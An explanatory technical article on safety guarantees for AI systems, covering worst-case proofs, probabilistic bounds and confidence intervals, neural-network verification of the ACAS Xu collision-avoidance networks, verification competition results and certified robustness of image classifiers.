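# Worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals in AI safety

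## What each kind of guarantee says

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement about whether, or how often, the system can fail, together with the proof or data that supports it. A failure is a run or an input on which the system violates its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Regulators have long asked for guarantees of this kind before they let an aircraft fly or a drug go on sale. They are harder to give for a neural network because engineers train it instead of writing rules that could be checked.

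*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals among the formal guarantees one can hope to give. In the participants' view, worst-case guarantees offer the strongest assurance, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems and are better suited to uncertain environments, but they can miss rare events and depend on an assumed distribution of inputs that may not hold in practice. Confidence intervals give a range at a stated level of confidence, and the participants saw them as a way to strengthen probabilistic results.

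Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. Its one specification is that it must never name a dose above the maximum on the drug's label. People use the chatbot a million times a day.

### The three statements as formulas

A worst-case guarantee has the form

> for all x in X, the specification holds on x.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the system does not fail on any input in the set X. The guarantee does not involve probability, and a single counterexample refutes it. For the chatbot, X might contain every message of up to 1,000 characters. No tester could try them all, so a proof has to cover them together by reasoning about the arithmetic inside the network. Researchers have done this for small networks, such as a family of networks that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The workshop's participants noted that strong bounds are difficult to achieve in practice for large language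 models. Some also worried that a method that exaggerates how bad the worst case is can push designers toward an overly cautious system. Too much caution can itself be unsafe, for example when a car brakes hard for every shadow.

A probabilistic guarantee has the form

> P(failure) ≤ δ, for x drawn from D.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, the system may fail on some inputs, but the chance that it fails on an input drawn at random from the input distribution D is at most δ. For the chatbot, D is the mix of questions that customers type. If that mix changes, the chatbot's failure probability can change too.

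A confidence interval, in the one-sided version that matters most for safety, comes with the promise

> P(p ≤ U(data)) ≥ 1 − α.

Here p is the true failure probability, which is fixed but unknown, and U(data) is an upper limit that a tester computes from test results. Whatever p is, if the tester repeated the tests and recomputed the limit many times, the limit would be at or above p in at least a fraction 1 − α of the repetitions. The confidence level is 1 − α, or 95% when α is 0.05.

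Engineers usually use a confidence interval to establish a probabilistic guarantee. Someone with a complete mathematical description of the system and its surroundings could calculate P(failure) directly, but hardly anybody has one for a trained network. So the engineer runs tests, computes U and offers it as δ. The resulting claim has two percentages, as in "at 95% confidence, the chatbot fails on at most 0.03% of questions". The 0.03% is a limit on the failure rate across customers' questions, and the 95% reflects the role of chance in the test results.

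Proofs can also be combined with statistics. Suppose a proof shows that the chatbot never fails on a message in X, and tests show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of customers' messages fall outside X. Then the failure probability is at most 0.1% with the same confidence, even if the chatbot fails on every message outside X.

### What varies at random

A probability of failure means little unless one knows what varies. Customers ask different questions, and the chatbot gives different answers to the same question because a language model picks each piece of text at random, with some choices more likely than others. The test results therefore depend on which questions the tester happened to try and which answers the chatbot gave. The confidence level accounts for both sources of chance in the test results.

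A failure probability of 0.1% could mean that one question in a thousand always gets a dangerous answer, or that every question gets a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. In the first case, anyone who asks the wrong question gets the dangerous answer every time, and a tester who repeats the same few questions thousands of times will probably never discover it. In the second case, a tester can find the failure by repeating any question enough times. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for considering only the choice of question. It holds one prompt fixed and bounds the probability that the model's sampling produces something harmful.

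In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of a test score in the same way. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single score and the model's sampling contributes 1/6. Asking each question repeatedly can therefore remove at most two thirds of the variance. Reducing the rest requires new questions, so ten answers to each of 1,000 questions are not equivalent to 10,000 independent tests.

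A guarantee can also be worst-case about inputs and probabilistic about outputs. An example is "For every x in X, P(failure on x) ≤ δ", where only the system's own sampling is random. It makes no assumption about D.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

The tester now picks 10,000 questions at random from those that customers ask, sends them to the chatbot and finds no overdose. Dividing 0 failures by 10,000 questions gives an estimated failure rate of zero. Statisticians have warned for decades that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. An estimate is only a best guess, and a safety claim needs a bound, meaning a number known to be above or below the true value, even if only at some confidence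 level.

The derivation is short. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean run implausible, so the tester rules out every p for which a clean run has a probability below α:

> (1 − p)^n < α, which is the same as p > 1 − α^(1/n).

After n tests with no failures, the remaining values of p range from 0 to U = 1 − α^(1/n), the zero-failure bound. If the true p is above U, the probability of seeing no failures, and so of wrongly reporting U as an upper bound, is less than α, which is why the confidence level is 1 − α.

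For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so U is close to −ln(α)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule of three when a study of more than 30 patients reports no complications.

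Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. At a million uses a day, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day, each of which shows someone an overdose. Lowering the bound to one failure a day at the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a system with a known failure rate would pass every test. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests 36.8% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses would do so 90.5% of the time.

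Hoeffding's inequality is more general but gives a far weaker limit from the same data. It applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the two-sided form, in which the chance that the average of n results differs from the true mean by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For an upper limit alone, the leading factor of 2 drops out. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to α gives t = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), which for 10,000 tests at 95% confidence is about 1.2%, or 12,000 failures a day.

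The gap is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for results that vary as much as a coin toss, whereas test results hardly vary when failures are rare. Its margin also shrinks only with the square root of n, so the tester would need about 17 million tests to reach 0.03% this way. The inequality is still useful when results are not just pass or fail, for example when evaluators grade each answer's harmfulness between 0 and 1. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme for regulators that uses the inequality to bound the error of an average of many robustness scores.

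### When some tests fail

The zero-failure bound is a special case of a much older method. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave limits for any number of failures. If k of n tests fail, the upper limit U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

> the sum, over j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = α,

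where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests fail. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − U)^n, and the equation returns the zero-failure bound. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have probability α.

A tester who wants both limits at once must split the permitted error between them, using α/2 in each equation. Nazeri and colleagues use this version. After a run with no failures, it gives an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Anyone comparing two published bounds needs to know which version each tester used.

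| Failures in 10,000 tests | Method, at 95% confidence | Upper limit | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 0.030% | 300 |
| 0 | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0.037% | 370 |
| 0 | Hoeffding, one-sided | 1.22% | 12,200 |
| 1 | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 0.047% | 470 |
| 3 | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 0.078% | 780 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is exact in the sense that it contains the true rate in at least a fraction 1 − α of repetitions. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for that reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), but the interval is often wider than it needs to be. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, a narrower approximation. They mainly criticize the textbook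 formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its width shrinks to zero when no test fails, which would imply that the true rate is known exactly. The formula also does badly with little data even when some tests fail. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The collapse to zero width seems decisive for safety testing, where a clean run, with no failures observed, is common. The preference for Wilson carries over less well, because the simulation behind it drew the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, while rare failures have rates close to 0. After a clean run of n trials, the one-sided Wilson limit is about 2.7/n. A system with a true rate just above that limit has about a 6.7% chance of a clean run, although the tester promised at most 5%. When somebody's safety depends on the bound, a slightly wider interval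 is the better choice.

Kaur gives a real example from the document that Anthropic published with its language model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model produced a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact two-sided confidence interval for this rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the document does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 responses, so nobody outside the company can compute the rate per response, which is the rate that users face.

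### What 95% confidence does not mean

The pharmacy's result does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the true value lies between the computed limits with the stated probability once the sample is in hand. He wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

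*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses a deliberately silly procedure to show that a confidence level describes the procedure and not a particular result. The procedure takes two measurements of some quantity. If the first is larger, it reports the interval from minus infinity to infinity, and otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of all repetitions yield an interval that contains the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the value.

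Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a procedure has its stated confidence level only if every assumption in the statistical model holds, including the assumption that nobody chose the result for presentation because it looked good. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of a chatbot, each with a failure rate that gives it a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test without a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%, and the company can then publish a false 95% bound on that version's failure rate.

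In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. They found misunderstandings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. Many participants mistook a confidence interval for a probability range around the true value.

Bayesian statistics provides the kind of statement people want, because it gives the failure rate p itself a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible rates before any test, and updates it on the results. The analyst can then say that p lies in a given range with 95% probability, as long as the audience accepts the prior. Bowyer and colleagues start from a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally probable. After k failures in n tests, this becomes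 a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. After 10,000 tests without a failure, its upper 95% limit is 0.03%, practically the same as the confidence bound, which may be why the misreading so often goes unnoticed.

That agreement depends on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge, puts more weight on rates near 0 and gives 0.019% from the same tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends openly including what one does know in the prior.

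Differences in prior opinion can change the answer much more. Suppose an engineer thinks the chatbot is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 uses or once in 100,000. After 10,000 clean tests, she would use Kaur's figures of 36.8% and 90.5% to calculate a 29% probability for the worse rate. A colleague who started at nine to one in favour of the worse rate would end at 79%. Both would report the same confidence bound of 0.03%. This is an advantage for a certificate that strangers have to trust, because the company's optimism can't affect the number. But whoever decides about the release needs to know how probable harm is, and calculating that requires a prior.

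### How the guarantees break

An incomplete specification weakens all of these guarantees. The pharmacy's chatbot could keep below the maximum dose on every possible input and still recommend two drugs that are dangerous in combination. Some customers would end up in hospital even though the proof was correct and the tests passed. Participants in the NSF workshop said that defining safety was still a major challenge. One reason is that much of what people mean by safety has no analytical form that a verification tool could check.

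A confidence interval that treats related tests as independent will usually be too narrow. The formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the tests are independent, and test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides n by the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%, though Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that a careful analysis should model the dependence directly. If prompts in a family always pass or fail together, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to 400 independent tests, and the bound is 0.75%. On one reading-comprehension test with several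 questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

A similar problem arises with skilled human testers. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use, invalidates probabilistic claims even when the tests are independent and plentiful. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. If one test drive in 100,000 involves snow, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 test drives include none. In that case, a car that handles snow and a car that fails on every snowy trip produce identical test results, though their failure rates for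 the owner are close to 0 and 1 respectively. Srivastava proves that whatever formula the tester uses to estimate the owner's failure rate, its expected error exceeds 0.2 for at least one of the two cars.

A bound from testing applies in use only under an assumption that links the two. For example, we can assume that no input is more than c times as frequent in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in testing, so with c = 10 the pharmacy's 0.03% becomes 0.3%. The snowy car violates this assumption for any modest c, and language-model tests may well do so too. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between the test prompts and the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how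 closely the collections resemble real attacks.

Distribution shift can also arise inside a larger system, which helps explain why the workshop's participants found probabilistic guarantees hard to combine. Each component's bound assumes a distribution of inputs, but in the assembled system a component receives the previous one's output, whose distribution may differ. Combining bounds can also lower confidence. If five components each fail with a probability of at most 0.03%, the whole system fails with a probability of at most 0.15%, but if each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75%.

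An adversary, someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure, is the most extreme form of distribution shift. If the true overdose rate were 0.03%, someone who sent the chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions would have a 95% chance of at least one overdose. A person who searches cleverly may need far fewer attempts, and can then repeat the successful question as often as he likes. Levy and Perl acknowledge that they make no claim about deliberate attacks, because their method follows aviation practice in treating failures as natural, random events.

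A worst-case guarantee holds against an adversary and under any shift in D, because it covers every input in X, no matter who picks it or how often. It doesn't cover inputs outside X. If the pharmacy's proof covers messages of up to 1,000 characters, an attacker can get around it by sending a message of 1,001. The workshop's participants observed that research on attacks against image recognition often restricts the attacker to small changes in pixel values, while practical disturbances include rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

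## Proving an aircraft collision-avoidance network safe for every input

The standard example of a worst-case guarantee for neural networks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. These networks were an early prototype, and verification researchers have used them as a test case ever since.

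Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017) that no number of simulations can show that a network has no faults between the tested points. Even if every encounter had ended well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be two per million encounters. Aviation standards for the worst failures are closer to one per billion flight hours.

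Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

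Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for the networks. Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in a region of inputs where the intruder is directly ahead. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Each property has the form of a worst-case guarantee, where a range for each input defines the set X and inequalities on the outputs are the specification.

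### Searching for a counterexample

Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, and computers can solve linear constraints efficiently. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which makes 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of cases.

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced, searches for an input that violates the property. It checks whether any assignment of values satisfies the allowed input ranges, the network's equations and the negation of the property all at once. Any such assignment is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for every input in the region.

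A toy network with one input and two ReLU units shows the steps:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. If the specification is y ≤ 1.5, Reluplex looks for an x with y > 1.5.

Reluplex starts with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and temporarily allows ReLU units to have outputs that don't match their inputs. Simplex might return x = 0 with both units outputting 0.8, which gives y = 1.6. But ReLU(0) is 0, so both outputs are wrong. Reluplex repairs the first unit by setting x to 0.8. The second unit must then output 0, y drops to 0.8, and the search has to start repairing again.

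Reluplex splits the problem into a unit's two linear cases after repairing that unit five times. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, because −x cannot be positive. Then y = x, which is at most 1 and contradicts y > 1.5. If x ≤ 0, the same reasoning gives y = −x and the same contradiction. Neither case allows y > 1.5, so the property holds.

Two units have four combinations of cases, but one split settled both because fixing the first unit's case narrowed the possible range of the second. This saving made the ACAS Xu proofs feasible. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, proving property 1 for 41 of the networks took more than 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing, and the attempts on the other four networks timed out.

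No cleverer algorithm is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, in which every clause links three true-or-false statements with "or". Katz and colleagues proved this by building such puzzles out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

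> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is exactly the clause "a or b or c". A network that adds up n such clauses can output n only if some input satisfies all of them. Anyone with a fast method for verifying every network would therefore have a fast method for 3-SAT and for every other problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe exists. This is a statement about the hardest networks, however, and the ones that engineers train may be much easier.

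### Bound propagation, with branch and bound

Most later tools rely on bound propagation. They calculate a range certain to contain every output the network can produce, then check whether the whole range satisfies the specification.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic. In the toy network, x lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both be large. The method is still sound, since a range that is too wide can only leave some true claims uncertified and never certifies a false one.

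Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives a tighter bound. On the half from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y ≤ 1. The same bound holds on the other half, which proves y ≤ 1.5 over the whole range. This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool bounds the output over the whole region, and if the bound is too weak, it divides the region and tries again on each part. It drops a part once it has proved the property there, and ends the search if it finds a counterexample.

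Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without any split. The CROWN family of algorithms carries such lines through a network layer by layer. α-CROWN adjusts their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, and β-CROWN also uses the information from each split when computing the lines.

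In a real network the slack in thousands of lines adds up, so splitting is still necessary. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so tools can split their ranges directly. This is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so tools split on ReLU units instead, much as Reluplex did.

Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition, show how much splitting contributes. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and applies CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. Three tools that do split proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the 47 that don't hold (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The time limit was 116 seconds per property, and many of the proofs took about two seconds.

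### How large a network can be

Eight teams entered the competition in 2025, which had 16 main sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) by proof or counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679.

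One set of tiny networks, with about 4,000 parameters, slightly inflates the 94%. The set accounts for almost a third of the properties, and the winner solved all of them. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. The organisers of each set choose its problems, and some remove the easy ones, so the shares in different rows of the following table can't be used to compare difficulty.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
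|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifiers for small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network here, VGG16, is about ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked for it are much more modest. They concern small changes to the pixels of one image, in some cases a single pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of the sky. A small input region fixes most ReLU units as active or inactive in advance, and the difficulty of verification depends more on the number of undecided units than on the number of parameters.

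Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, and the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers to make verification possible. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of their properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the score isn't good evidence of one, because the team had removed the images with easy counterexamples. A tool that declared every property true would probably have received the same score. On other sets, ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers.

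*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method certifies that the model's next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The results are useful evidence about GPT-2 but not a worst-case guarantee, because the method depends on a safety multiplier, and the evidence that the multiplier is large enough comes from random sampling and attacks. A multiplier of 1.5 proved too small. With 2.0, the tests on GPT-2 contradicted no certificate in 150 cases, but the method certified 40% instead of 54% at one size of change. The 150 cases come from 50 samples at each of three sizes, so even if the tests never miss a counterexample, the rule of three gives at best an upper bound of about 6% on the share of samples with a false certificate.

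The chatbot filters in the table are closer to the pharmacy's problem, since one of them screens medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The proofs cover only the small network, and only inside a box drawn around several rewordings of a sentence, so they don't apply to a rewording that falls outside the box. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 were false.

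Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard bound-propagation software must keep the network's weights and all the coefficients of its bounding lines on a single processor. They split the work across several processors, using techniques developed for training large models. The added memory lets a tool compute bounds for a larger network but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

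### When a proof can be wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the competition has no direct way of doing so. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the proposed counterexample. If it works, the tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, as many as it gains from 15 correct answers. A false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

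Rounding is one source of false proofs. A verifier's mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. If the specification for the toy network were y ≤ 1, the true maximum would equal the limit, and an error of one part in ten million could turn a proof into a counterexample. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

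The 2026 results appear to include a real example. In a set of 50 properties about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 and PyRAT reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have given opposite answers on at least one property. Neither lost any points, probably because the rules give full marks to a counterexample that misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, but don't count it against a tool that claimed a proof. This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but someone certifying a car would want to know which answer holds on the car's chip. They could avoid the question by proving the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

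### From the network to the aircraft

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties is "the aircraft do not collide". They describe the advice that a network gives at one moment, whereas a collision results from a long sequence of moments. If s is the current position and motion of both aircraft, N(s) the advice, and f the laws of flight, then the next state is

> s′ = f(s, N(s)),

and the new state determines the next piece of advice. Analysing the whole cycle is called closed-loop verification. One way to do it is to start with a set of states and calculate where they can all lead, one step after another. The calculated set has to be slightly too large at each step, and over a hundred steps the excess can become so big that the set includes collisions that could never happen.

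We can also prove safety without following the aircraft step by step. Suppose we find a set S of collision-free states and prove that for every s in S, the next state f(s, N(s)) is also in S. Then an aircraft that starts in S never leaves it. The proof covers only one step, and a verifier can do it if f is written as part of the network. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 properties and disproved the other six. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small quadrotor drone, but there f is a neural network that imitates the drone's dynamics. The proofs apply to the imitation, and somebody still has to show that the real drone behaves like it.

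*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) used closed-loop analysis to work backwards from collisions, and found starting points from which the prototype's networks guide the aircraft into one. It found them even though it assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight ahead. In one trace, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet in eleven seconds while the system advises a weak right turn and then a strong one. Four of the 45 networks give advice during those seconds, and proofs about each network separately would not reveal what happens when the system switches between them.

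Real sensors also make errors. Katz and colleagues tested, in five situations, whether one network's advice stays the same when all five inputs may be off by up to some amount δ. In three situations the advice was stable for every δ they tried, up to 0.1 on the network's own scale. In the other two, an error of 0.05 could change it. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault, because any system that sometimes advises "left" and sometimes "right" must have a boundary where a tiny difference in input changes the advice. But both answers need to be safe near the boundary, and checking that again requires analysing the closed loop.

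### Properties nobody wrote down

A verifier checks only the properties it is given, and good properties are surprisingly hard to write. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the property needed correcting. By contrast, the counterexample to Property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table, for which simulations had also given some evidence, and the team planned to retrain the network.

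Nine years later, VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 new monotonicity properties for the same networks, each requiring an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. It is unclear whether any of these violations could endanger an aircraft, but the ten original properties had not ruled them out.

Trying to cover such gaps by assuming the worst about everything can make a system less safe, a concern raised in *Science of Safe AI*. Suppose the proof has to cover an intruder that can turn in any direction at any moment, and sensors that all err by their maximum at once. Almost any course might then end in a collision, and the only system that passes may be one that swerves away from every aircraft it detects. A needless swerve can put the drone in the path of a third aircraft that the model left out. Property 1 offers some protection against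 needless swerves, because it limits how badly the network may score "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and slow.

The designers of the wider ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs, handled the same tension with probabilities. They modelled likely aircraft movements and sensor uncertainty, then computed advice that makes collisions less likely while minimising unnecessary alerts. This advice leaves some risk of collision by design, so even a proof that the networks copied it perfectly would not prove that the aircraft never collide.

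## Certifying image classifiers against small changes, by proof and by sampling

The ACAS Xu properties can cover whole regions of the sky because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning. An image classifier's inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a stop sign. Researchers therefore usually start from one image and require that no small change to it alters the label:

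> for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, f(x + δ) = f(x),

where x is the image, f the classifier, δ the change and r the radius. This is a worst-case guarantee in which the set X contains every image within a distance r of x. Many trained networks violate it badly. An attacker can find changes too small to see that flip the label, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

Two common measures of the size of a change are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

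The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius. Both conditions are needed because a certificate shows only that the label is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst possible changes. *LiST* (2026) explains that accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed more often.

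### Training a network to be verifiable

The most popular defence without a guarantee is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for a small change to an image that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. The resulting networks resist known attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Under attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 2/255, the network labelled 73% of images correctly. A verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

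Certified training makes the verifier's job easier by including its bounds in the training objective. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives a range for every class score over all allowed changes, and training penalises ranges that leave room for a wrong label. Tighter bounds than intervals would seem preferable, but they usually produce worse networks, apparently because they make the objective less smooth. Intervals alone are costly too, since they push the network toward being too simple. Recent methods therefore minimise a mixture:

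> (1 − w) · (error on the attacked image) + w · (worst error that the interval bounds allow).

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaced the first term with a measure of how far the network's output on the attacked image differs from an adversarially trained teacher's output on the original. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the network reached 65.1% certified accuracy, compared with 56.0% for interval training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.2%, compared with 88.7% for the teacher. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell much more, from 73.6% to 53.7%, and certified accuracy was 35.8%.

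Melis and colleagues list the teachers' own certified accuracy as about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to support that conclusion, since even if they were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share the verifier could certify would be 26%. De Palma certified 17.4% of 500 images for a similar teacher on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

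### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another way to get a proof is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the list of class scores by at most L·d. The label can only change once another class catches up with the leading one, so for Euclidean changes the network keeps its label within the radius

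> r = (top score − second score) / (L·√2).

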